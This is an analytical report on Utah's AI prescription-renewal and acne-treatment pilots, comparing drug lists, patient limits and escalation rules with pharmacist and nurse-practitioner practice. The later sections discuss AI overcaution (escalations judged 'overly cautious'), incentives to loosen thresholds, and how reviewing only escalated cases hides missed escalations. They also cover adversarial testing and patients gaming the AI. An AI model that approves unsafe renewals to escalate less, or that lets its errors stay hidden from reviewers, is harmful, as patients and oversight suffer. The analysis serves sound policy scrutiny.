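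A pharmacist's emergency refill supplies the patient until the prescriber can decide, whereas a Doctronic renewal replaces the prescriber's decision and can last 90 days. The pharmacist may also know the patient, and can at least see whether she looks unwell. The Office accepts much of this, and writes that the comparison is "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". It makes a similar concession about emergency departments, where doctors often prescribe without a full record but can examine the patient and check her pulse and blood pressure.

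In the memorandum's most damaging admission, the Office writes that a patient's history over time is "most clinically informative" in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats, because the right dose depends on how her kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last decision. Neither a check of Surescripts nor a single conversation with the AI reliably reveals those changes. So the state chose the setting where missing information matters most, and tried to compensate by limiting the drugs and having physicians review the first renewals.

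### Options A, B and C

The memorandum sets out three ways to handle health records:

- Option A would let the AI renew a drug only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a record.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of those steps on the patient's first or second visit. If she declined, the company would record her reason and could still renew the drug.
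- Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

The Office recommends B. It argues that A would add little safety, because the drug list already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring and a physician still reviews every renewal in the first phase. It also argues that patients under B would be no worse off than those who get renewals from telehealth companies or busy clinics, and that the pilot would produce useful data.

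The memorandum later contradicts its claim about laboratory monitoring. The Office asks for current blood results before Doctronic renews several anticlotting drugs or chlorthalidone, a diuretic, all of which were on the approved list. Physician review does not solve this problem, because a doctor who sees only what the software has gathered cannot consider a kidney test that nobody retrieved. Under the original agreement, physicians also review every renewal only during the first phase.

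The Office also overstates how much A would burden patients. It warns that the rule would most affect people without a regular doctor, and cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. National estimates range from 9.7% to about 25%. But under A, those people could take the free appointment and then get their renewal. The rule would turn away only those who could not or would not take the appointment, and the Office has no estimate of how many that would be.

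A better argument for B is the data it would produce. Patients' reasons for refusing would show whether the obstacle is privacy, a technical fault or the lack of any earlier record, and Utah could use this information well beyond the Doctronic pilot. B would produce much weaker data on whether renewals without a record are safe, because if our patient's kidneys fail six months later, the evidence will probably be in a hospital chart that Doctronic has never seen.

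B is reasonable for drugs where a recent test or diagnosis would rarely change the prescribing decision, but that does not justify it for the whole list. Where the decision depends on a recent result, the Office's own reasoning supports a firm requirement for one. The Office already does part of this by requesting blood tests before certain renewals.

It is unclear whether B took effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's slides for the medical board include improved health-record requirements, which would fit either A or B. The Office's web page on the pilot mentions no such condition, but its status update describes a service that had been running for about three months, so the update was probably written before the memorandum.

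### Drugs that need no prescriber

If a prescribing decision is routine enough to delegate to software, a patient might reasonably ask why the law requires a prescriber at all. In 1951, Congress required a prescription for any drug whose toxicity, other potential for harm or method of use makes it unsafe without a practitioner's supervision. Every other drug is nonprescription by default. According to an FDA overview in the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript* (2026), the agency looks for a wide gap between the effective dose and a harmful one, a condition that people can recognise and manage themselves, and little potential for misuse. Companies often have to test whether consumers understand the label and can tell if the drug is suitable for them.

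These criteria closely match two parts of the definition of routine, having the necessary facts and doing little harm if wrong, but they do not include frequency. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Push for Nonprescription Drugs Risks Cost Shift to Consumers* (2026) quotes a blunter version from Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, who said that "everything should be over-the-counter" unless it is addictive, unsafe or needs monitoring. Lisinopril would not qualify because it needs monitoring.

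A newer rule covers drugs that buyers cannot use safely with a label alone. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets a company sell such a drug without a prescription if the company adds a step to ensure that people choose or use the drug correctly. The FDA's example is a questionnaire to determine whether the drug is right for the buyer. The drug can also stay available on prescription, so someone who fails the questionnaire can still see a doctor. The rule took effect on 27 May 2025, according to Hayes (2025) in *Convergence*. At an industry conference that October, Hayes reported, Theresa Michele, then director of the FDA's nonprescription drug office, said the perfect candidate would need no laboratory tests, have simple dosing and interact with few other drugs. Michele added that such drugs are rare.

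A web tool that assesses whether a person can take a statin, a type of cholesterol drug, is the most developed attempt to meet this standard. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* describes TACTiC, a study of the tool. AstraZeneca, which sells the statin rosuvastatin as Crestor, funded the study. Volunteers aged 20 to 75 entered their medical history, cholesterol results and blood pressure. The tool applied the 2018 American cholesterol guidelines and told them they could take 5 milligrams of rosuvastatin, should not take it, or should ask a doctor.

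The tool ruled out the drug for 10,332 of the 12,624 people who completed the assessment, or about 82%. It directed the others to a virtual visit with a clinician, who made a separate judgment from verified test results without knowing what they had entered. The study included 1,196 people. The clinicians' judgment matched the tool's outcome in 90.7% of cases at the start of six months of treatment and 98.1% at the end. LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 35.5%, and nobody had a serious adverse event related to the drug.

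TACTiC is good evidence that people can start a suitable drug without a doctor if they have the necessary measurements to enter. The tool asked for cholesterol and blood pressure values and could refuse anyone whose values did not qualify, and participants had to complete a shorter assessment before each reorder. These checks make a first statin prescription more routine, in the sense that matters here, than a lisinopril renewal without a kidney test. However, clinicians assessed only people whom the tool had not refused, so the 90.7% does not measure how many of the 10,332 could safely have taken a statin. Also, only 4% of participants had limited literacy, so the result is a poor guide to how the wider public would manage.

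Even with these results, Americans cannot buy a statin without a prescription. The FDA had rejected earlier applications from manufacturers, largely because it doubted that consumers could tell whether they should take a statin. Steven Nissen, who led TACTiC, expected the agency to review the new tool soon after the results came out in 2024. In October 2025 a consultant told Hayes that AstraZeneca would probably be the first company to apply under the new rule. That December, Livornese (2025) noted in *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* that the rule had not yet increased the choice of nonprescription drugs. In a guide, the consumer health site GoodRx says only that AstraZeneca "may seek" approval. There was no public report of an application by December 2026.

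A prescription can still be useful when the decision to prescribe no longer needs a doctor. Most health plans stop paying for a drug once people can buy it over the counter, Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026. An insured patient could therefore pay less for a statin that an AI renews than for the same statin bought over the counter.

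## Limits on drugs, patients and tasks

A state can limit a prescriber's authority by drug, patient and act. Doctronic's AI may renew lisinopril for the woman in rural Utah because the drug is on its list, she is a Utah resident with an existing prescription, and renewing is the only act its agreement allows. If her blood pressure has risen and she needs 20 milligrams instead of 10, the AI cannot raise the dose, because that is not a renewal.

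A regulator can tighten one limit to make up for loosening another. Utah lets Nolla Health's AI start new treatments, which goes further than renewing existing ones, but only with acne creams and similar products.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A permitted list, or closed formulary, names every drug a prescriber may authorise, while a forbidden list leaves the prescriber free to authorise any drug not on it. The difference matters most for drugs that nobody considered when writing the rules.

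The Legion Health pilot excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as alprazolam) and antipsychotics, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Those exclusions alone would let the AI renew lithium, a mood stabiliser that becomes toxic at doses not far above the effective one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the agreement, signed in mid-March 2026, also has a defined formulary, so the AI may renew lithium only if someone deliberately added it to that list.

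Human prescribers can usually prescribe any drug that isn't specifically forbidden to them. A nurse practitioner may prescribe nearly anything that suits her field and training, though some states withhold certain controlled substances. Other rules list the only drugs a practitioner may supply. Under *Utah Admin. Code 156-17b-623* (2024), a state pharmacy rule, some practitioners who dispense drugs themselves may dispense only an eyelash treatment, one weight-loss injection and the drugs on a separate list for online prescribers, even if they are free to prescribe thousands of others.

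A drug list also does not specify how the prescriber decides. The prescriber may follow a protocol whose conditions determine the decision, such as the one a clinic nurse uses to renew blood pressure drugs, or may have discretion to weigh the facts.

Doctronic's AI can renew only the drugs on its list, but it has a good deal of discretion in doing so. The contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to apply "evidence-based clinical guidelines" and limits the number of renewals according to "the accepted standard of care". It does not specify the blood pressure or test result at which the AI must stop renewing any particular drug.

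### How states limit pharmacists and psychologists

Pharmacists who start patients on hormonal contraception work under much tighter rules. Oregon and California introduced this arrangement in 2016, and more than half the states have since followed in some form. In Oregon, the patient fills in a health questionnaire, and the pharmacist checks her medical history, possible pregnancy, other medicines and blood pressure in a fixed order. The questions are based on federal criteria that rate each contraceptive for each medical condition, from 1 (no restriction) to 4 (an unacceptable risk). Combined pills, which contain oestrogen, get a 4 for women who have migraines with aura, because they raise the risk of stroke. If a patient's blood pressure is 140/90 or higher, the pharmacist cannot give her a combined pill, but may offer one without oestrogen or refer her to a doctor.

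Utah's version, which dates from 2018, covers adults and relies on a physician's standing order. After two years the pharmacist must stop supplying the drug unless the patient shows that she has consulted a primary care or women's health clinician.

Most of the safety in these protocols comes from the limits on patients. A combined contraceptive pill that suits one 36-year-old is dangerous for another who smokes heavily. Doctronic's original list includes eight combined contraceptives, and its contract requires no blood pressure reading before the AI renews one. Renewing a prescription is easier than starting one, since someone should have checked the patient at the outset, but blood pressure can rise while a patient takes these drugs.

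Under a collaborative drug therapy agreement, a physician authorises a pharmacist to manage treatment for the physician's patients. Utah law calls this collaborative pharmacy practice. Clinics often use these agreements for warfarin, an older anticlotting drug whose dose depends on a blood test called the INR. Many patients need a result between 2 and 3. An agreement might require the pharmacist to raise the weekly dose by 5 to 15% if the result is a little low, to test again within two weeks, and to call the physician if the result is above 5.

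A pharmacist may adjust the dose of a drug more dangerous than almost any on Doctronic's list, while Utah's renewal pilots may not adjust any dose. The pharmacist has a test result that shows whether the last change worked, and the physician who signed the agreement chose the pharmacist and can withdraw the agreement. The drugs the AI renews are mostly safer, but it usually has no measurement to work from.

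From 2018, Idaho pharmacists could prescribe for conditions named in state rules, including cold sores and uncomplicated urinary tract infections. In 2019 the state dropped the list and kept general criteria. A pharmacist may prescribe for a condition if it needs no new diagnosis, if it is minor and usually clears up by itself, or if a simple test can guide the decision, as a throat swab does for strep. In an emergency, she may also supply enough of a drug to last until the patient can see someone else. She must consider whether the act fits her education and experience, and whether a reasonable and prudent pharmacist with similar training would do it.

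This standard-of-care rule has an advantage over a list, because nobody has to amend it when a better drug becomes available. It works only if the professional can recognise the limits of her own competence and can lose her licence for ignoring them. The rule would transfer poorly to AI, because no settled body of practice defines a reasonable and prudent AI system and the company would be judging the limits of its own product.

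State laws generally give prescribing psychologists discretion over drugs defined by their purpose, the treatment of mental disorders, so a psychologist may prescribe sertraline for depression but not lisinopril for blood pressure. This limit is less clear when a drug has several uses. Propranolol treats high blood pressure, migraine and the physical symptoms of anxiety, and Doctronic's list includes it for all three uses. A psychologist could start it for anxiety and would then be responsible for its effects on the patient's heart.

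Illinois deals with this by limiting the patients as well. Its prescribing psychologists may not treat anyone under 17 or over 65, anyone who is pregnant, or anyone with a serious medical condition such as heart disease. Psychiatric drugs are most likely to cause problems elsewhere in the body for these patients. The Doctronic contract sets no age range and excludes no medical condition by name, so the AI has to find out about a pregnancy or failing kidneys by asking.

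### The five pilots compared

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the prescribing formularies range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs. The table lists each pilot's limits.

| Pilot | Drugs | Patients | Acts allowed | Acts excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | About 190 common drugs, none controlled | Utah residents with a verified prescription | Renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days | New prescriptions, changes to treatment |
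| Legion Health | Maintenance psychiatric drugs; no controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Utah residents already prescribed the drug; pregnancy, mania, suicidal thoughts and severe side effects go to a clinician | Renewals | Diagnosis, new prescriptions, dose changes, switching drugs |
| August AI | Common maintenance drugs, none controlled | Patients whose physician has already ordered the drug | Renewals | New prescriptions, changes in dose or frequency |
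| Nolla Health | Topical acne drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid | Adults without severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drugs | Diagnosis, initial prescriptions and renewals | Any oral drug |
| Expect Fitness | None | Adult women who need pelvic floor therapy | Assessment, symptom screening, exercise and care plans | Anything beyond conservative physical therapy |

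Legion's ban on benzodiazepines adds little, because they are all controlled substances anyway. The ban on antipsychotics adds more, because most of them are not controlled. They can cause weight gain and diabetes, so patients need regular blood tests.

Descriptions of the Expect Fitness pilot show that it can be hard to tell which patients a pilot is limited to. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes it as physical therapy after childbirth. ASCO AI in Oncology describes it as being for adult women, a broader group that would include a 60-year-old with incontinence.

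### Does Doctronic's list match its description?

Utah officials have described Doctronic's formulary more narrowly than the signed list supports. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list consists of maintenance drugs and explicitly excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". The contract names only controlled substances as an excluded class. Its Schedule C lists 192 drugs, with one or two diagnoses for each but no dosage forms or strengths.

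The list includes levothyroxine, which replaces thyroid hormone. Patients on a stable dose normally have a thyroid blood test every 6 to 12 months. The list also includes furosemide, a strong diuretic for heart failure and swelling, whose label calls for periodic checks of kidney function and electrolytes such as potassium. Hydroxychloroquine, for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, is also listed. Its most important check is an eye examination, because years of use can damage the retina, but doctors also order periodic blood counts.

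The memorandum itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins. Metformin and five statins are on the list.

The Office may have meant only drugs like warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which all need close monitoring and are not on the list. The claim would hold on that narrower reading. But the Office also relied on the exclusion when it recommended letting patients decline to share their health records. Furosemide alone undermines that argument, because a patient whose kidneys are failing may need a different dose, and the contract does not require the AI to obtain her test results.

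The problem is smaller for levothyroxine. A patient with a normal test in March can safely have a 90-day renewal in June. The state could allow that renewal but bar any that runs past the date of her next test, which would be better than simply including or excluding the drug.

Other entries do not fit the description of maintenance drugs. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two directors told the medical board that the AI renews only drugs for "specific chronic conditions". But Schedule C includes a cough and cold syrup, benzonatate for coughs, and ondansetron for nausea and vomiting. It also includes metoclopramide, another nausea drug, which can cause a lasting movement disorder. Its label therefore warns against treatment for more than 12 weeks, but a single 90-day renewal covers nearly 13.

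The list contains ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and several other painkillers, but regulators described it as excluding drugs for pain management. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* repeats that description. The regulators may have meant opioids, which are not on the list.

Ketorolac is the most worrying of the painkillers. The tablet label limits treatment to five days, including any injections the patient had first, because longer use can cause stomach bleeding and kidney damage. Doctronic's shortest renewal is 30 days. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, which some people use for seasonal allergies, and renewing those could be reasonable. But the list doesn't specify which form is covered, and ketorolac appears under "Inflammation/Pain", while two other allergy eye drops appear in a separate class for the eyes.

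The missing dosage forms cause a similar problem with medroxyprogesterone, which the list describes as a contraceptive. American women who use it for contraception get an injection about every three months. The tablets treat other conditions, such as irregular periods. Either Schedule C gives the wrong purpose or it includes an injectable, though the Office says it excluded injectables.

Listing a drug allows the AI to renew it but doesn't require it to. The AI should refuse to renew a month of ketorolac tablets, and in the first phase a physician would also have to miss the error for the renewal to go through. But both safeguards rely on judgment, and the formulary adds no protection in this case. Adding the form, the strength and the longest permitted course to each entry would easily fix this.

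### Drugs removed and safeguards proposed

The Office has since removed two of the 192 drugs, flecainide and butalbital, according to its FAQ.

Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, particularly in people with damaged hearts. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly objected to it, and the May memorandum recommended removing it and antiarrhythmic drugs in general. Flecainide was the only drug on the list whose stated purpose was to treat arrhythmia, so the broader recommendation mainly affects what Doctronic might add later.

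Butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. Doctronic's list included it in a headache pill with acetaminophen and caffeine. Federal rules had long exempted that combination from the controls on other barbiturates, so a ban on controlled substances did not exclude it. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had promised on its public page that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances". The memorandum does not mention butalbital, and the FAQ does not explain why it was removed from the list.

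For several drugs that stayed on the list, the memorandum proposed new conditions:

- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which reduce clotting: before each renewal, the AI would ask about unusual bleeding or bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started drugs such as aspirin, and any recent or planned procedure. One yes would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, a physician would see the patient at about day 90 and review the case twice a year after that, and Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file.
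- **Prednisone and similar steroids**: the AI could never renew a short course with a falling dose by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months, with checks for high blood sugar, bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic: Doctronic would need a blood test of kidney function and salts on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician would see the patient at day 90.

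These conditions would make part of the list more like the contraception protocol, with rules for each drug about who may have it and for how long. They also fit badly with the existing renewal periods. A patient on long-term prednisone who got a 90-day renewal at the start would still have a month of tablets left when her day-60 visit was due.

The proposal's coverage is uneven. It omits ticagrelor, which is on the formulary, works much like clopidogrel and also causes bleeding. The proposal also omits furosemide, although it can deplete the body of water and salts more severely than chlorthalidone. The Office was responding to drugs that board members had singled out, not systematically reviewing all 192, which may explain the gaps.

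It is also unclear whether Doctronic has adopted any of this. The FAQ's answer on contract changes lists the two removals and a new rule for moving to the second phase, but no drug-specific safeguards. The Office can impose safeguards without amending the contract's text, so the omission does not prove that it dropped them.

### When the AI makes the diagnosis

Nolla's AI has to decide whether the patient has acne, judge how severe it is and choose a treatment, without a clinician's earlier diagnosis to rely on. The Office calls this a care pathway pilot and says starting treatment carries "higher clinical responsibility" than continuing it.

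Nolla's drugs add little risk. Adapalene, a close relative of tretinoin, has been available without a prescription since 2016. The state bars Nolla from ordering isotretinoin, which treats severe acne but can cause birth defects. Pharmacy Times' *FDA rolls back some requirements for isotretinoin containing treatments for acne* describes the national programme to keep the drug from pregnant patients.

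The AI also has less discretion than Doctronic's. According to Nolla, it can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. A list of safe drugs can still allow poor treatment. For example, dermatologists advise against using clindamycin alone for acne because bacteria become resistant to it, and a pathway can require a second product with it.

The pilot includes moderate acne, even though the Office describes the condition as "low-acuity". Nolla must stop or escalate if the patient scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale that usually runs in whole numbers from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe), and moderate acne is a 3. Doctors often add an oral antibiotic for moderate acne, but Nolla cannot order one. Some patients may therefore get weaker treatment than a dermatologist would choose, and acne can scar while they wait to see if the treatment works.

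The pregnancy limit, by contrast, is stricter than common medical practice. Doctors commonly prescribe azelaic acid to pregnant women, but Nolla's AI has to turn all of them away. This tradeoff is sensible because software can apply the rule reliably and those patients can still see a doctor.

A drug list offers little protection against a wrong diagnosis. Rosacea can look like acne, and tretinoin may irritate it, but the patient will probably notice and the damage is rarely permanent, which made acne a good first choice. This reasoning applies less well to pink eye and urinary tract infections, which Zach Boyd, the Office's director, gave Managed Healthcare Executive as examples of work routine enough for AI. Antibiotic eye drops are mild, but a contact lens wearer with a red, painful eye may have an infection of the cornea and could lose sight while using drops meant for something else.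 To make a pink eye pilot safe, the state would have to restrict which patients are eligible, for example by excluding anyone with eye pain, blurred vision or contact lenses.

Utah is also testing a different arrangement in dentistry, in which hygienists use an AI tool to make certain diagnoses without involving a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The state expands what the hygienist may do, and a trained person still examines the patient.

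Nolla's AI can also renew the treatments it starts. After Nolla's first 100 patients, the AI may renew a cream for a condition it diagnosed without a clinician confirming the diagnosis before treatment began.

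## When the case must go to a clinician

A request can satisfy every limit on drugs and patients and still need a doctor. The woman in rural Utah takes a listed drug, lives in the state and has an old prescription. But if she has fainted twice since her last renewal, a doctor should find out why before she gets another 90 days of lisinopril.

Escalation means passing a case like hers from the AI to a physician or another clinician with wider authority. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its FAQ that every clinical agreement defines the conditions that require escalation, and that the tool cannot continue when one of them is met. Doctronic's contract defines most of these conditions only in general terms.

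### What triggers an escalation

A hard stop is a fixed condition that bars the AI from proceeding without a clinician, even if the rest of the case looks reassuring. Legion Health's pilot has the clearest set. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy in its summary of the agreement. TechRepublic also lists worsening symptoms and any mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. The pilot has not yet used these rules with patients. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, that the company still planned to launch by the end of the year.

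The AI can also judge that a case is too complex for it, even if no fixed condition applies. Doctronic's pilot relies mainly on this judgment. The contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to refer a case when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient may be having a problem with the drug. The contract does not give the thresholds, so readers cannot tell whether two fainting spells would exceed them.

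Finally, patients in all the prescribing pilots can ask for a clinician at any point without giving a reason, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to the company.

Hard stops often depend on the AI's judgment too. They prevent the AI from continuing once it has identified a reason to stop, but it still has to identify that reason. Nolla Health's AI must stop if a patient's acne is above a set severity, but the AI scores the severity itself, so it will carry on if it scores a severe case as moderate. Legion's AI can stop for mania only if it recognises it in what the patient types.

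### One renewal, step by step

Our patient's request can leave Doctronic's automated path at several points:

1. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with AI and how it will use her data. If she does not accept this, she has to go back to her doctor's office.
2. An outside service checks her identity against a federal standard. If the AI still cannot identify her, it apologises and gives her an email address for technical support.
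3. She photographs the old bottle or label. If the AI cannot read the prescription or match the name to hers, she gets the same email address. If the drug is not on the formulary, the AI may not renew it, and the workflow does not specify where she should go next.
4. The AI checks Surescripts, the national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, her case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
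5. The AI asks its medical questions. Her case goes to a physician if her answers fall outside the guidelines, make the case complex or raise a safety concern.
6. If the AI approves, the renewal goes to her pharmacy, after a physician's review in the first phase. The pharmacist can still escalate it to a Doctronic physician.

She can also ask for a physician at any step. After a limited number of renewals, she must see a clinician in person or by telehealth before getting another.

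The technical support email is the weakest part of this workflow. Suppose a patient married last spring and the bottle still has her old surname. Her blood pressure is fine and the drug is right for her, but the AI cannot match the name. She is given a technical support address, and no clinician learns that she is about to run out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ lists a mismatch in identity or records among the triggers for handing a case to a person. Under Doctronic's contract, the only such mismatch that triggers an automatic handoff is a conflicting prescription. The company must display her right to ask for a physician throughout, but she may not think to use it after being sent to technical support.

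The contract does not specify whether an escalated patient has to buy one of Doctronic's $39 video visits. Nolla's patients can request a free consultation with a physician at any hour, according to the Office.

Urgent cases must also reach a clinician quickly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later web page on Legion, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, promises "immediate review by a licensed clinician" for risks such as suicidal thoughts. But TechRepublic reported that urgent cases must reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. With eight-hour days, that allows three working days before a case enters the queue, where it may wait longer. A suicidal patient cannot wait that long. Delay can also harm patients who are not in crisis. Legion's formulary includes venlafaxine, an antidepressant that can cause dizziness and nausea within a day or two of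 stopping. If a patient runs out on a Friday and the AI escalates her request, she may need an emergency refill from her pharmacist to get through the weekend.

### How pharmacists and nurse practitioners refer patients

Pharmacists who prescribe contraceptives have referral rules that resemble hard stops. One example is Oregon's blood pressure limit for combined pills. The pharmacist takes the reading and checks it against the limit, so referral does not depend on her judging whether the case is complex or on the patient knowing that her blood pressure is high.

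Some of these rules also keep the patient's regular clinician informed. A California pharmacist who supplies a contraceptive must notify the patient's primary care provider or, if the patient has none, give her a written record and advise her to see a clinician. Doctronic's escalation protocol sends cases to the company's own physicians and does not require them to contact the doctor who first prescribed the drug.

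The consultation duties of nurse practitioners are much looser. In Texas, a nurse practitioner who prescribes must have an agreement with a physician that includes a general plan for consultation and referral and a plan for emergencies. The law does not list the symptoms that require a call to the physician, so she has to recognise when a case is beyond her, which her clinical training prepares her to do. She can also examine the patient when an answer seems odd.

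Nolla's exclusions work like the pharmacist's rules, though Nolla's AI has to rely on photographs and the patient's own answers. Doctronic's contract is closer to the Texas agreement, since it relies on the AI to recognise when it can't handle a case. That is a lot to expect without published thresholds. A better contract would set fixed conditions for referral for each drug and leave other cases to the AI's general judgment of complexity. For lisinopril, the conditions could include pregnancy, fainting, swelling of the face and the lack of a recent kidney test.

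### Needless and missed escalations

The AI can make two kinds of error. In a needless escalation, it sends a clinician a request it could safely have approved, which delays the patient and takes up the clinician's time. In a missed escalation, it approves a renewal a clinician should have stopped or looked into.

Making the AI more cautious usually reduces missed escalations and increases needless ones. Suppose 1,000 people request renewals, and 50 of those renewals would be unsafe. The company can choose between two settings, with these invented results:

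| | Cautious setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests escalated | 45 | 35 |
| Safe requests escalated needlessly | 235 | 65 |
| Safe requests approved | 715 | 885 |
| Unsafe requests approved | 5 | 15 |

Moving to the looser setting spares 170 people a needless wait but lets through 10 more unsafe renewals, which is 17 people spared for each extra unsafe renewal. That might be a good trade for fluoride toothpaste, but it would be a terrible one for the anticlotting drug apixaban.

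Suppose clinicians review only the cases the AI escalates. At the cautious setting, they review 280 cases and find that 84% did not need escalation. At the looser setting, they review 100 and find that 65% did not. The looser setting triples the number of unsafe renewals, but the AI seems to the reviewers to have improved, because every unsafe renewal is among the cases they never see.

The study of the online statin tool had the opposite problem, because its clinicians could not count the needless refusals.

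Doctronic's contract avoids both problems in the first two phases by requiring physicians to check every decision. In the third phase, the company analyses escalated cases every quarter, but only its monthly review of 5 to 10% of all processed renewals can reveal missed escalations.

Doctronic has already discussed loosening its system. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations "overly cautious" in the first five months, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If this means lowering a threshold, patients would face the trade-off in the table. But the company could also make the AI better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones, for example by adding a question or obtaining a blood test, which could reduce both kinds of error. Oskowitz may have meant this, since he also mentioned how well the AI discerns "subtle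 differences in diseases". Either way, a count of overly cautious decisions measures only one kind of error. The company should also have to show how many unsafe renewals the AI approves after the change, which is easiest while physicians still check every case.

### Does a company gain by escalating less?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies must treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and that it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". The claim about agreements is roughly true in the first phase, when a physician has to read every case anyway. Later, escalating less saves physician time, because most approved cases no longer need a physician.

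*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month and that consultations with a physician are free. If a consultation cost Nolla the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit, it would use up nearly eight months of one patient's fees. The real cost may be lower, but Nolla still saves money when patients don't need a doctor. The state also presents this reduced need for doctors as a benefit of the pilots, saying it frees clinicians for harder cases.

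Doctronic's incentives are harder to work out. The benchmarks in its contract include the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification and, in the third phase, the time from request to pharmacy. More escalation would worsen both, but the contract sets no targets for them, so it is unclear whether a high approval rate helps the company advance. If Doctronic charges escalated patients for a video visit, it could profit from escalating more.

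Legal liability pushes companies towards caution. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. But a missed escalation leads to a lawsuit only if someone is injured and connects the injury to the renewal, while each avoided escalation saves the company money with certainty and immediately.

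The reporting rules have a similar weakness. Doctronic must tell the Office about any adverse health outcome of a renewal that it "becomes aware" of, so it need not report an unsafe approval as an adverse outcome if the patient was not harmed. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), has a broader definition. ALEC is a conservative group that generally favours lighter regulation, but its bill counts a serious risk of harm as an adverse event and specifically includes "failure to escalate care". Utah could adopt that definition in its agreements, but someone would still have to review the approved cases to find the failures.

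### The patient who does not know, or does not say

Suppose our patient is five weeks pregnant and doesn't know it. The AI asks whether she could be pregnant, and she says no. It approves the lisinopril, which could harm the fetus. A physician who reads the conversation sees nothing wrong and agrees, so the case counts as a correct approval, although a pregnancy test would have prevented the approval.

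Checking every decision cannot reveal every missed escalation, because some can be found only if the reviewer learns something the AI didn't know. The Office requires "zero missed hard stops" before a care pathway pilot such as Nolla's can move to lighter review, but if a patient wrongly answers that she is not pregnant, the missed stop may never be counted.

Daniel Grossman and colleagues measured this kind of error in a 2008 study of the contraceptive pill. About 1,270 women in El Paso, Texas, used a checklist to decide whether they could safely take a combined pill, and a nurse practitioner then assessed each woman. About 39% had a medical reason to avoid the pill, and the checklist missed about one in six of these women. Most of the women it missed had high blood pressure they did not know about. The checklist also wrongly ruled out about 7% of all the women, mainly because they mistook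 other headaches for migraines.

An AI could do better on the headaches by asking follow-up questions, but questions would not help with blood pressure if nobody has taken a reading. Doctronic's AI may renew combined pills without a blood pressure reading. The women in El Paso were deciding whether they could use the pill, whereas Doctronic's patients already have a prescription, so fewer of them should have a reason to avoid it. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many unsafe renewals the AI would approve, but it shows which kinds it would tend to miss.

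Other patients know about a change but do not mention it. Someone on lisinopril may use a potassium-based salt substitute, which can raise her potassium to a dangerous level. If the AI asks about "medicines and supplements", she may not think to mention a seasoning. Asking specifically about salt substitutes would probably catch this. Better wording may not be enough to catch mania, because a patient in the early stages can feel wonderful and report that the antidepressant is working better than ever.

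Some patients will hide things on purpose. A patient who admits to suicidal thoughts may have to wait for her antidepressant, and she may fear that the clinician will send her to hospital. After one escalation she also knows which answer caused it. Doctronic's identity check stops her from opening a second account, but the contract does not address a patient who starts again and answers differently. The contract's rule on conflicting information would cover this if the AI compared the two attempts. The company should be able to do that because it logs every decision.

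The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's system under "adversarial usage", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat it. The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users. That may be true of the risk from people trying to trick the AI into supplying a forbidden drug. But a frightened patient who leaves out one fact to keep her medication is a much more typical user, and doctors miss such omissions too.

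Access to a health record would help with some of these cases, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its May memorandum whether the pilot should depend on it. But no record shows a pregnancy that nobody has discovered. A pharmacist can escalate a renewal after finding that the patient's blood pressure is high at pickup, but a busy pharmacist has little reason to check when the renewal looks normal.

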